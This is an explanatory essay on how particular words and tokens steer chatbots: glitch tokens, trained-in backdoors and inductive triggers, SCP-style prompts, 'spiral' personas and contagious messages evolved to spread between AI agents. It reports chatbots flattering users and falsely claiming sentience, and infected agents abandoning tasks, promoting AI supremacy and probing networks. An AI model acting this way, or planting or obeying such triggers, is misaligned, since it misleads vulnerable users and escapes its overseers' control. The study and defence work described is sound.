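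Neither ' petertodd' nor ' Leilan' is on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of the fifty tokens closest to GPT-J's average token embedding. This suggests that GPT-J had learned at least something about them. GPT-3 may have too, which would help explain why these two tokens had recognisable themes when so many others did not. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI never published GPT-3's embeddings and GPT-J was trained on different text.

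The most useful evidence on ' petertodd' is a comparison with ' gmaxwell', another Bitcoin developer's username that is also a glitch token. Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what would happen if each steered human civilisation. Almost 60% of the replies for ' petertodd' mentioned AI or computer algorithms, and almost 25% mentioned Ultron, a robot villain from comic books. For ' gmaxwell', about 4% mentioned AI and none mentioned Ultron. The made-up name "petertogg" gave the same low figures. So the result can't be a general effect of glitch tokens, and the Bitcoin connection doesn't explain it either. Something about this particular token mattered, perhaps just where its poorly trained embedding ended up.

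A change in ChatGPT supports the same conclusion. Until 14 February 2023, ChatGPT stalled when asked to repeat ' petertodd' and wrote nearly mystical poems about it. Afterwards it wrote doggerel praising a Bitcoin developer. Watkins thinks the most likely explanation is that the system had begun to split the string into ' pet', 'erto' and 'dd', which a move to a new vocabulary would cause. The username was as rare as before, and its usual context was still cryptocurrency. Once the model could read the pieces, its verse reflected that context instead of mysticism. If the mystical poems had been inherited from the texts in which the name occurs, they should have survived the split. ChatGPT may have changed in other ways that day, so the comparison isn't perfect.

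' Leilan' probably got some of its associations from texts about gods and dragons, while the dark output for ' petertodd' was probably an accident of training. Watkins's prompts also contributed to these frames. "Tell me the story of petertodd and the duck" is a request for a folktale, and "In conversation with the deity" already mentions a god. Bare requests to repeat a string are better evidence of an unrequested frame, and their results were far more chaotic. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody can now run the missing comparisons.

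### Glitch tokens in 2025 and 2026

Watkins notes that GPT-4 has a different vocabulary from GPT-3 and therefore doesn't show the ' petertodd' effect. But new vocabularies bring new glitch tokens. In 2025, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". It had evidently learned part of the word's meaning but not which language it belonged to, and the mistake didn't introduce a character or story.

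In the broadest recent survey, Tang and colleagues asked ten open models, including several from 2026, to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens failed at least one test. That is far more than the quarter of one per cent that Rumbelow and Watkins found "truly weird", mainly because these tests are much easier to fail. Between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting test, which is weak evidence that they would disturb a conversation.

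Some failures change the topic. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but took "fortawesome", a single token, for a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues repaired such tokens by splitting the same characters differently. Their method searches for a split that the model handles well and uses it only for the faulty token. It fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average, without worsening how the model handled any normal token.

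The repair also works as an experiment because it changes the tokens but not the text. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. A second model judged the replies and agreed with human raters 93% of the time. The string's meaning, genre and frequency on the web were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference. Odd tokens can evidently weaken refusals without cues from genres such as horror or scripture.

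Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the Opus 5 report is about ordinary English words. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, found that the words "see the below", followed by a dash on a new line, could make Claude write the rest of the user's message instead of answering it. Asking Claude to "see the story below" produced a story. Hruss attributes this to Claude behaving like a base model that had received an unfinished text. Other users had mixed success reproducing the effect. One got it about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than thirty attempts on Claude's website and then succeeded through the API.

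In July 2026, a hobbyist measured a closely related effect by sending Claude a message of only three hyphens, as described in the blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. Claude sometimes asked what the user wanted and sometimes wrote a whole document, including a short story of more than 10,000 characters about a woman named Marisol. Replies to ten identical messages ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

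In Markdown, a formatting language, three hyphens make a dividing line. Two hyphens have no meaning, and when Claude received them, it correctly replied that the message looked empty. Two hash signs, which begin a heading, produced even longer documents than three hyphens did. So the effect depended on a mark that belongs to documents, as the likelihood-ratio account would predict, because people often put dividing lines in documents but almost never send one as a chat message.

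This is the clearest recent case of one short input triggering fiction that nobody requested, but the input is among the most common marks on the web, so rarity doesn't explain the effect. The effect also required unusual conditions. Without a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, Claude wrote documents in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With a one-line prompt telling it that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did so in 0 of 24, a large difference despite the small samples.

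### Triggers that someone trained in

A person who controls part of a model's training can deliberately create a trigger by pairing an input with a behaviour in the training data so reliably that the model learns to produce the behaviour from that input alone. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

Early backdoors in language models used rare strings as triggers. In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a backdoor could survive when someone else trained the model further for a new task, such as detecting spam or judging whether a review is positive. Inserting the trigger into a text then changed the model's verdict, because the attacker had trained the model to respond to it. A rare string keeps the backdoor hidden because ordinary users almost never type it, so the model passes ordinary tests.

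*LoRA Users Beware* (Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Brown University and the software company Atlassian, has since shown that the string needn't be rare. The group trained models to sort texts into classes, using a popular method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters. In some of the training data, each text of one class contained an extra item such as a date. The untouched version of one model put 14,003 of 25,000 test texts in the first of two classes. After training with a date planted in that class, the model put 24,686 of them (99%) there when a date was added to every test text. When the date had been planted in the second class instead, the model put 98% of the texts in the second class.

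Country names and web formatting tags also worked. These are all ordinary items with no natural connection to the classes, but training had given them an enormous likelihood ratio within that one dataset. The group counts an item like "2014-09-25" as a single token, though most tokenisers would split it into several. It also gives the share of altered training texts as 100% in one place and 50% in another, so the strength of the effect is uncertain. These models only sort texts, so the result doesn't show that one planted word could give a chatbot a new persona.

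### Old bird names and a trigger nobody wrote down

Planted behaviour can spread far beyond the training data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) introduced the model trained on archaic bird names that Marks and colleagues discuss. The model gave nineteenth-century answers even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

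These answers appeared without any bird name in the prompt, so no rare token acted as a switch. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the names' period from the effect of their rarity, since the old names are rarer today than the modern ones. A strict test would train a second model on equally obscure modern names, though these seem unlikely to make it mention the telegraph.

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues does involve a switch. They trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals in the second film, in which the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the Terminator's murderous goals from that film, the opposite of what it had been trained to do. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model linked the year to the behaviour using what it had learned about the films before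 this training.

This case is a hybrid because fine-tuning established the character, but the model had already learned the association that 1984 triggered from ordinary text. A filter that searches the training data for a suspicious word paired with bad behaviour would find nothing, because the data contains no such pair. The trigger is also just a year that appears fairly often in text.

### Telling a planted trigger from a natural association

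Suppose a tester finds that the word "eldritch" makes a chatbot write horror instead of plain answers. The cause might be an ordinary association, a fault in one token, or a backdoor.

The easiest check is to change the word's tokens but keep its meaning, for instance by altering the capitals or adding a hyphen. An association with horror should mostly survive, since a model can usually still recognise the word. The effect of a glitch token should largely disappear, as it did in most of the repairs by Tang and colleagues. A backdoor tied to one exact string may disappear too, so the check mainly shows whether the effect depends on the specific token, not whether the cause is a glitch token or a backdoor.

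Testing related words is more informative. If the chatbot has learned that "eldritch" belongs to horror, then "cyclopean" and "unhallowed" should also have some effect, which should grow as such words accumulate and shrink when the rest of the prompt is businesslike. A crude backdoor would be triggered by only one of these words, and it might also override the rest of the prompt, as the date did in the experiment by Sekhsaria and colleagues. Inductive backdoors weaken this test because they exploit the same kind of association that related words share.

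Behaviour that doesn't fit the word's meaning can also suggest a backdoor. Horror is a natural response to "eldritch", but a sudden recommendation for a particular brand of candle would need explaining. Another test is to try the word on unrelated models. They learned from much of the same web, so a natural association should appear in several of them, if not equally strongly, while a backdoor should appear only in one model and others derived from it. However, behaviour confined to one model isn't proof of tampering. The token ' petertodd' produced sinister text in one version of GPT-3 and mostly benign text in another, though nobody had planted anything.

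A very specific trigger doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The hobbyist who sent Claude the three hyphens also sent it the unfinished title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of". The system blocked the reply in 12 of 12 attempts. It blocked none when the number was removed or the cartographer was changed to a blacksmith. If a security team had found this pattern in a model of unknown origin, it would have looked very much like a backdoor, but it was almost certainly an accident of safety training.

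People with access to the model's internals or training data can do more to find planted triggers. Kurita and colleagues suggested inserting each word of a vocabulary into many texts and recording how often the model's verdict changes. In their tests, planted triggers stood out as rare words with an extreme effect. The method would help less with a planted date, because dates are common. Sekhsaria and colleagues report that when the planted item was present, their altered models concentrated attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others, on fewer tokens. A word strongly associated with a genre might have the same effect.

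The training data is the most direct evidence of whether an association was planted. If "eldritch" appears there in thousands of horror stories, the model learned the association from ordinary writing. If it appears in a cluster of near-identical examples, each followed by the same odd behaviour, someone probably planted it. For most commercial models, only the developer can inspect the training data.

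## Can a user's vocabulary draw a chatbot into fiction that nobody asked for?

On 17 July 2025, the investor Geoff Lewis posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies to him. Lewis is managing partner of Bedrock, an early backer of OpenAI. Two days earlier, he had said in a video that a "non-governmental system" was targeting him, and the replies seemed to confirm it. They described a "sealed internal containment event", gave it the file code RZ-43.112-KAPPA, and called the person involved "Mirrorthread" (Know Your Meme, 2025).

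Many readers recognised the style of the SCP Foundation ("Secure, Contain, Protect"), a collaborative horror project whose contributors describe monsters and uncanny objects in the form of confidential reports. Know Your Meme reprints one about a 1978 home computer that has become sentient. It starts with an item number and an "object class", continues with "special containment procedures" and a description, and has gaps where a censor has apparently removed names. Nothing in the report indicates that it is a story, and a model that continues a text with this convention has no natural place to add that it made everything up.

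The newsletter Garbage Day concluded that Lewis had "accidentally triggered an SCP roleplay". Lewis presented the chatbot's replies as fact, so if the newsletter is right, he received fiction he hadn't asked for.

### The wording of the prompt and its premise

One of Lewis's prompts began "Return the logged containment entry involving a non-institutional semantic actor" and later included a request for a "sealed classification". None of these words is especially rare. Engineers write about containment, linguists about semantics and security analysts about actors. But few documents outside SCP fiction combine them, so the whole phrase, like "Once upon a time", is probably much stronger evidence of its genre than any single word in it.

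The prompt also presupposes that the entry exists. ChatGPT could have denied this, but once it accepted the premise, it had to invent an entry, and the vocabulary may have determined only what it looked like. A matched rewording such as "Please show me the secret file that OpenAI keeps on me" would help to separate the effect of the premise from that of the vocabulary. If ChatGPT invented a file for that request too, in the style of an office memo, the false premise would explain the invention and the SCP vocabulary only its style. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

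*It Doesn't Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre…* (Victor Tangermann, Futurism, 2025) describes a less controlled test, in which an X user called David RSD asked ChatGPT what was archived under RZ-43.112-KAPPA. ChatGPT replied that no such designation was publicly known. It said the code resembled those used in military projects or fictional media, and suggested an internet hoax or "creepypasta", a horror story that people copy around the web.

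The code is about as rare as a string can be, yet ChatGPT answered sensibly. It named fiction as a possible source of the code but didn't write any, so rarity alone evidently wasn't enough to draw it into fiction.

David RSD then pasted several of Lewis's posts and one of Lewis's prompts into ChatGPT. ChatGPT soon wrote its own archive entry, with a "threat origin", a "trigger event" and a warning that the system would log any attempt at replication. When David RSD asked sceptical questions, ChatGPT called the entry a "generated hypothetical reconstruction" and compared it to worldbuilding.

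The quick change from denial to participation fits the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues measured. But the pasted posts also made clear what sort of entry the user expected, and the model might have written one just to meet that expectation. This was also a single conversation, and the same prompts could have produced different replies in another run.

### Memory and flattery

ChatGPT can carry information from one conversation into the next. Max Spero, who runs an AI company, thought this memory played a large part in the Lewis case. Lewis wrote that ChatGPT had recognised the pattern "over months". If so, much of the vocabulary may already have been in ChatGPT's memory before he typed the prompts in the screenshots. David RSD got similar output, presumably without such a history, so months of stored memory don't seem to be necessary, though the posts he pasted in could have supplied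 the vocabulary instead.

Tangermann puts most of the blame on ChatGPT's eagerness to please. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because it made the model too flattering. Flattery could well explain why ChatGPT accepted the premise, but not why it replied with a containment report, since a legal memo would have pleased the user just as well. The best available explanation for the choice of format is the wording of the prompts and of the earlier conversations. Futurism's staff also easily got ChatGPT to produce "containment logs", which again used terms from Lewis's posts.

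The Atlantic gave a similar explanation for why ChatGPT had produced disturbing material in conversations about Molech, a deity in the Hebrew Bible. Its training text presumably included such material. "Molech" is a rare name with strong associations, but it was also the subject of the conversations, so other wording might have produced similar responses. The article adds that people who find material about Molech on Wikipedia or YouTube can judge it by the site it appears on, but a chatbot presents it without that context, which is equally true of SCP reports.

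### The "spiral" personas of 2025

The Lewis case involved one person and a genre that existed before chatbots. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes a much larger group of cases in which chatbots and their users seemed to develop a new genre together. The users reported that their AIs had "awakened". The AIs had acquired names and personalities, and they wrote manifestos about their own consciousness, which the users posted on Reddit.

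The manifestos shared much of their vocabulary. "The Spiral" stood for AI unity and self-awareness, and "recursion" meant roughly the same. "The Flame" stood for the AI's awareness, and its human partner was often called a "Flamebearer". Many messages contained glyphs (strings of emojis and alchemical symbols), and some contained nothing else. Lopez considers the alchemical triangles a good indicator of such a persona.

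Alchemical symbols are rare in ordinary text, but "recursion" is a standard programming term, and "spiral" and "flame" are everyday words. The combination makes the vocabulary distinctive, as in the SCP prompts. However, the chatbots produced most of this vocabulary. To show that it draws a chatbot into the persona, researchers would have to find it in users' messages before the chatbot used it.

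The best evidence of that kind comes from "seeds", short prompts that users shared to awaken other chatbots. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with one. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5 and got the expected kind of persona about half the time. Text in a prompt can therefore bring out the persona, even in a model that users considered less prone to it than GPT-4o. But most seeds also describe or evoke the character they are meant to produce, often the way a jailbreak does, so a user who pastes one in is asking for that role. Nobody has compared seeds with plain descriptions of the same character.

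The way Lopez collected the cases limits what they can show. Lopez searched by hand for this pattern in hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit. People whose chatbot briefly mentioned spirals and then went back to helping with a spreadsheet had no reason to post about it. Lopez also recognised cases partly by their shared words, so it is unsurprising that nearly every case contains them. Users also copied seeds and manifestos from each other. However, Lopez notes that some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied them. This is reasonable evidence that the models contributed something, but it doesn't show how often they did.

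The timing is evidence against vocabulary as the main cause. People could have typed "recursion" and "spiral" into GPT-4o from its release in May 2024, yet Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few until the end of March, and then a sudden rise in early April. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise. Users credited the memory feature that OpenAI introduced on 10 April, which may also have contributed, although it seems to have come slightly too late. A change in the model or the product explains a sudden rise much better than a change in how people write.

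Users' interest in mysticism was one of the strongest predictors, along with heavy drug use and mental illness or neurodivergence. The few personas that opposed the Spiral seemed to be mirroring their users. Romantic or sexual role-play did not appear to be a factor, so a habit of writing fiction with the chatbot was apparently not what led people into this. In a reply to the essay, one reader objected to the comparison with parasites. The reader argued that people who believe a sentient being needs their help will naturally spread its messages, and that their beliefs explain this more than the style of the text does.

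The vocabulary may now have a source in training data that didn't exist in early 2025. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant for the training data of future models, and Lopez recommends that AI companies filter them out. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) makes the more general point that online discussion of AI becomes training text for later models. A model trained on thousands of such posts could learn that "recursion" and "flame" together belong to a conversation with an awakened machine, much as it learned what sort of text contains "eldritch".

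### What complete chat logs add

Screenshots and Reddit posts show only what users chose to publish. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the full logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, a total of 391,562 messages. The team defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest, and had a Gemini model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the researchers nearly as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

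Markers of flattery appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. In 21.2%, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Such claims were much more common in longer conversations, perhaps because they kept people talking, because long conversations led to them, or both. How common these behaviors are among ordinary users can't be estimated from this sample, since the participants volunteered because of harm and many came from a support group.

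The study's codes record behaviour, not word choice, so they can't show whether unusual vocabulary came before the claims of sentience. In one log, a user asked the chatbot for a ritualistic message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, and it supplied one that called the character "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The liturgical language accompanied a change of persona, but the user had asked for the persona and was carrying it from chat to chat by hand.

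Flattery may be enough to cause delusional spiraling, even if the user's vocabulary plays no part. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) varies the degree of flattery in a formal model of a chatbot and its user, and finds that flattery can lead even a perfectly rational user into a spiral. This doesn't show that flattery was the only cause in any real conversation.

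Vocabulary and flattery can also be hard to separate. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants graded how chatbots dealt with deluded users. One noted that GPT-5 had corrected a user but, in the same sentence, reinforced the delusion by "using similar vocabulary as the user". The facts in such a reply are right, but its style still supports the false belief. Another grader first thought ChatGPT's "fancy language" was feeding a delusion, but on a closer reading found that it was repeating the same content. Readers of dramatic screenshots could easily make the same mistake.

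### Messages bred to spread between agents

In real conversations, the user's wording, beliefs and history all vary at once. Simulations with AI agents (models that act on their own using tools such as files and messages) have no human user, so researchers can change one thing at a time. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an idea can spread between agents when each agent that adopts it passes it on.

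They evolved the messages using a language model, Kimi K2.5. Kimi wrote a set of candidates, the team tested how well each one spread, and Kimi rewrote the best for the next round. Some messages carried harmless ideas, such as a love of whales. Others called for AI to dominate humans, or for an action such as running an unknown script.

In the first setting, six agents, one of which already held the idea, worked on a shared coding project. An agent counted as infected if it clearly advocated the idea in its private notes by the end. Harmless ideas spread in nearly every model tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

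In the second, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in their files. The messages that called for an action infected the next agent in 61% of first encounters. In later encounters, the rate was 55% when the infected agent had saved the message in its personality file, which is part of its system prompt, and 17% when it had saved it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

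Some of the agents' output reads like an unrequested story. An agent that had been writing functions for a simple cipher received a message full of whale imagery that asked about its last "breach". It answered in the same terms, saying it had realised that "code without purpose is just noise". Agents infected with the idea of AI supremacy abandoned their tasks and filled their notes with overwrought science fiction. The change went beyond style, because they also acted on the idea, for example by writing scripts to spread the message. Agents went as far as sending commands to probe the surrounding network in only one trial in twenty.

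### Where the strange vocabulary came from

The evolved messages often shared an odd style, whatever their subject. They mentioned resonance, echoes and mirrors, described the reader as a "node" in a network, and used mock-technical jargon. A natural explanation is that these words make a message contagious, so evolution selected them.

To check, Papadopoulos and colleagues had Kimi write two new sets of unselected messages, one with the original instructions and one with a reworded version. The table shows the share of messages in which a second model detected each theme.

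| Theme | New, original instructions | New, reworded instructions | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes, mirrors | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Consciousness, persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Mock-technical jargon | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| A coming "convergence" | 50% | 45% | 14% |

Most themes were about as common after selection as before, and talk of a great convergence became rarer. So the vocabulary came mainly from Kimi's associations with self-spreading ideas. It also varied more than the examples suggest, since only about a quarter of the messages used the language of resonance.

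The rewording changed the name of the personality file from "SOUL" to "system" and removed references to memory wipes. Between the two columns of new messages, talk of consciousness and persistence fell from 96% to 53%, while mock-technical jargon doubled. The genre changed a lot after a modest change in the instructions, even though "soul" is a common word. But the rewording also removed some content, so it isn't a clean test of vocabulary. The controlled tests of wording covered next are designed to solve this problem.

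Other models showed similar habits when they wrote such messages. The science-fiction "nodes" appeared in 96% of Gemini 3 Flash's messages and 91% of Qwen's, but only 12% of Llama 3.3's, an exception the researchers call mysterious. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, before the spiral posts, so the newer models may have learned the association from text of that kind. But Claude 4, from May 2025, already talked a lot about consciousness and resonance in conversations with itself. The spiral posts had only just begun then, so they are unlikely to explain its behavior.

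A model can also start using this vocabulary when nobody else has used it first, so a chatbot that talks about resonance may not have picked it up from the user. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini repeatedly revised itself with the aim of happiness. In one run it called itself the Prism, the Resonator, the Weaver and the Gardener by turns, returning to the same few names every four or five rounds, and each new persona criticised the one before. When the aim was improvement, Gemini still named its personas but they formed an orderly progression, and when the aim was freedom there were no personas.

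### Does the vocabulary help a message spread?

Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model rewrite the messages without the recurring themes. In the coding project, the rewritten messages spread less well, especially the harmful ones. Rewriting the messages around two of the themes usually reduced their spread less, so the drop wasn't only due to disturbing carefully tuned text.

In the second setting, the plain versions of the harmful ideological messages mostly did worse, but one about American dominance did better. Most action messages did about as well in plain language. The exception was a cryptocurrency advertisement, which had used the themes most heavily and spread far less on Gemini 3 Flash without them. Some messages that were evolved from scratch under instructions to avoid the themes also spread well. The researchers conclude that the themes help somewhat but aren't necessary. They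 suggest that the strange style may make harmful ideas more acceptable to a model, like a mild jailbreak.

They also recorded the internal activity of two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, as the models replied when given either themed messages or plain ones with the same idea. They used the average difference as a direction representing the themes, then compared it with known directions for various characters. In both models, the closest characters included "oracle", "echo" and "eldritch", and "student" was among the most distant. In Qwen, "assistant" was also among the most distant. A vocabulary made up largely of ordinary words like "node" and "mirror" can thus move a model's internal state towards the characters of horror and prophecy.

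Artificially strengthening this direction made both models more likely to contact another agent when asked what they wanted to do. But the researchers caution that the themed messages may have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea, in which case the direction would partly represent those appeals.

### A warning that worked

The agent's situation often mattered more than the style of the message. Agents with an empty personality file were easier to infect, and those with coding tasks were harder to infect, mostly because the tasks distracted them from passing the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. Similarly, the one-line system prompt stopped Claude from answering three hyphens with a story. A strong style of its own did not protect an agent playing a pirate, which agreed in pirate talk to install the software and pass on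 the instructions.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the system prompt. It warned the agent that some other agents carried ideas designed to spread themselves, and told it to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. In the main tests, this stopped the action messages completely. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files.

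Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve messages that could get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none had spread beyond the first new agent. They ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5 and accept that a cleverer attack, such as a jailbreak that made the agent ignore its system prompt, might succeed.

The warning described the actions requested of an agent instead of listing suspicious words. Those actions stay the same when an attacker rewrites the messages in plain English. A filter for "resonance" would have missed about three quarters of the evolved messages and blocked many legitimate messages from physicists.

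## Is it the rarity of a word or its meaning that does the work?

When researchers stripped the strange themes from the agents' contagious messages, they may have also removed some of the persuasion, so the test could not isolate the effect of vocabulary. Other studies make cleaner comparisons, although most were designed to answer other questions. Some replace common words with rare ones and keep the task the same. Others use common words or numbers and vary their associations. The results so far indicate that rare wording makes a model somewhat less accurate, while a word's associations change what the reply is about. None of these studies measures whether a model enters a fictional frame.

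### Rare words in the same task

A matched rewording keeps a prompt's meaning and changes only the property under test. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tried to build such pairs for word frequency, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written in words. GPT-4o-mini produced ten versions of each problem with "less common, more complex words" and ten with "more common, simpler words". The team scored each version with a formula and kept the rarest and the commonest:

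sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

Here f₁ to f_K are the frequencies of the sentence's K words in general English, which the team estimated with *wordfreq*. The formula is a geometric mean, so on the Zipf scale a sentence's score is the average of its words' scores. In a ten-word sentence, replacing a word that scores 5 with one that scores 2 lowers the average by 0.3, which halves the sentence's frequency. Replacing all ten words with ones that score 0.3 lower has the same effect. The study is therefore about wording that is uncommon throughout, and it provides little evidence about a single striking word in an otherwise plain request.

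Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared both versions with the original. The team kept a problem only if all three were sure the meaning was the same, which left 738 of 1,319 problems. The team also reworded a set of commonsense questions in the same way.

| Model | Maths, rare wording | Maths, common wording | Commonsense, rare wording | Commonsense, common wording |
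|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% | 70.43% | 72.35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% | 67.47% | 69.74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.49% | 88.75% | 75.30% | 77.04% |

Common wording raised accuracy in maths by about 8 points in all three models, which for DeepSeek-V3 meant 59 more correct answers. The gap persisted in larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the smallest model gained 5 points and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gained nearly 8. The gain on commonsense questions was only about 2 points.

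Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because the instructions also asked for "more complex" words. On a standard readability formula, the maths problems with rare wording score a US school grade of 6.35, compared with 4.36 for those with common wording, and their sentence structure is also more complicated. Lu and colleagues reply that complexity and frequency are only weakly correlated in their data. In a separate translation test, common wording still did better in 144 pairs whose sentences were equally complicated by one measure, but they report no such check for maths.

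In some of the published translation examples, the rewording also changed more than frequency. The rare counterpart of "Feral children may have faced severe child abuse or trauma" is "Untamed children may have undergone intense child exploitation or mental harm". Exploitation is not the same as abuse, and "mental harm" is not a rare phrase. In another pair, two tunes from a film became "musical selections from the cinematic production", which is more formal. It is difficult to make a whole sentence rarer without also changing its register.

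White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, controlled rarity more tightly. They used a grammar test in which a model should assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair. In one pair, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is correct and "Splicers weren't flounced" is incorrect, because "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. They generated the whole test three times with the same grammatical contrasts, each time drawing the nouns, verbs and adjectives from a different band of the Zipf scale: 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2, and 1.2 to 2.2.

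Rare words made the sentences much less probable but hardly affected the models' ability to choose the grammatical sentence in each pair. Seven base models lost 0.6 to 2.6 points of accuracy between the most common band of words and the rarest. The losses were concentrated in tests that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object. Accuracy on one test of passives fell by about 14 points. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement mostly held steady and sometimes improved. Native speakers also had trouble with the kinds of sentence on which the models declined. They couldn't decide on about a third of the rarest pairs, often because they didn't know a word.

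White and Arase also checked how often the words in each sentence go together in ordinary English. In the rarest band, 86% of the pairs they extracted, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, compared with 9% in the original test. So even combinations of rare words that were missing from the corpus did little harm to the models' ability to recognise grammatical sentences. This makes me doubt that rarity alone caused the 8-point loss in maths, though solving a problem requires more than recognising a correct sentence. The results have no bearing on genre, because White and Arase didn't sort the words by the kind of text they come from or ask the models for a reply.

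Models do seem more willing to drop a word's usual meaning when the word is rare. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) told nine models that a familiar Mandarin noun had a new English meaning, such as "apple" for the word for "programmer", and then asked for a translation. The models used only the new meaning in 70.92% of translations for high-frequency words, 75.33% for medium-frequency words and 78.97% for low-frequency words. The rest of the sentence had a larger effect, with a rate of 64.29% when it suited the old meaning and 85.86% when it suited the new one. Even when the prompt told them to ignore any new rule, the models followed it 59.70% of the time.

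"Eldritch" is strongly associated with horror, but this result suggests that context may override a rare word's usual meaning more easily than a common word's. If a user explains that Eldritch is the name of the office printer, the horror association might fade faster than it would for a printer called Ghost. Wu and colleagues tested dictionary meanings in translation, so their result doesn't show whether genre associations behave the same way.

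### Common words with strong associations

Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". "Yellow" is an everyday word, and a man's favourite colour is almost no evidence of his job. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). They paired each of 109 prompts with a control that left out the irrelevant idea. In this example, the control was "He works as a". They counted how often the reply to the full prompt was closer in meaning to that idea than the reply to the control. Without leakage, the figure should be 50%. The thirteen models scored between 67% and 78% on one measure of similarity. Post-trained Llama models leaked more than their base versions, so post-training doesn't necessarily suppress such associations.

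A word can affect a model's output through a meaning that the sentence doesn't use. Gonen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt about a woman who "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak and who stayed at home the next day with an injury. GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle. This makes it more plausible that "spectral" in a physics question could shift a reply towards ghosts.

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether the leakage came from models building a consistent picture of one person. They attached the irrelevant idea to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than before. They then mentioned places and activities with a gender stereotype and asked for the gender of an unnamed person. When the person only encountered something stereotypically female, such as walking past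 a flower shop, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, an encounter had 73% of the effect of taking part, such as shopping at the flower shop.

This weakens the objection that "eldritch" in a user's message is evidence only about the user. If associations spread from Henry to Michael, they might also spread from the user to the assistant. However, the prompts in this study were very short, and the models had to guess from almost no other evidence. A real request contains much more evidence about what reply is needed. All but one of the models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

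An experiment with larger models is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Before the question came five examples in which someone asks for a number and the assistant gives one. The numbers have no logical connection with the party. There were ten conditions, including:

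- no examples at all
- neutral numbers: 284, 371, 517, 742 and 853
- lucky or sacred numbers, such as 7, 108 and 777
- numbers from science fiction and literature: 451, 1984, 2001, 9000 and 802701
- numbers that suggest crime or emergencies, such as 187 and 911
- numbers that neo-Nazis and other extremists use as codes, such as 88 and 1488
- nonsense words, such as "blarn" and "trivok"

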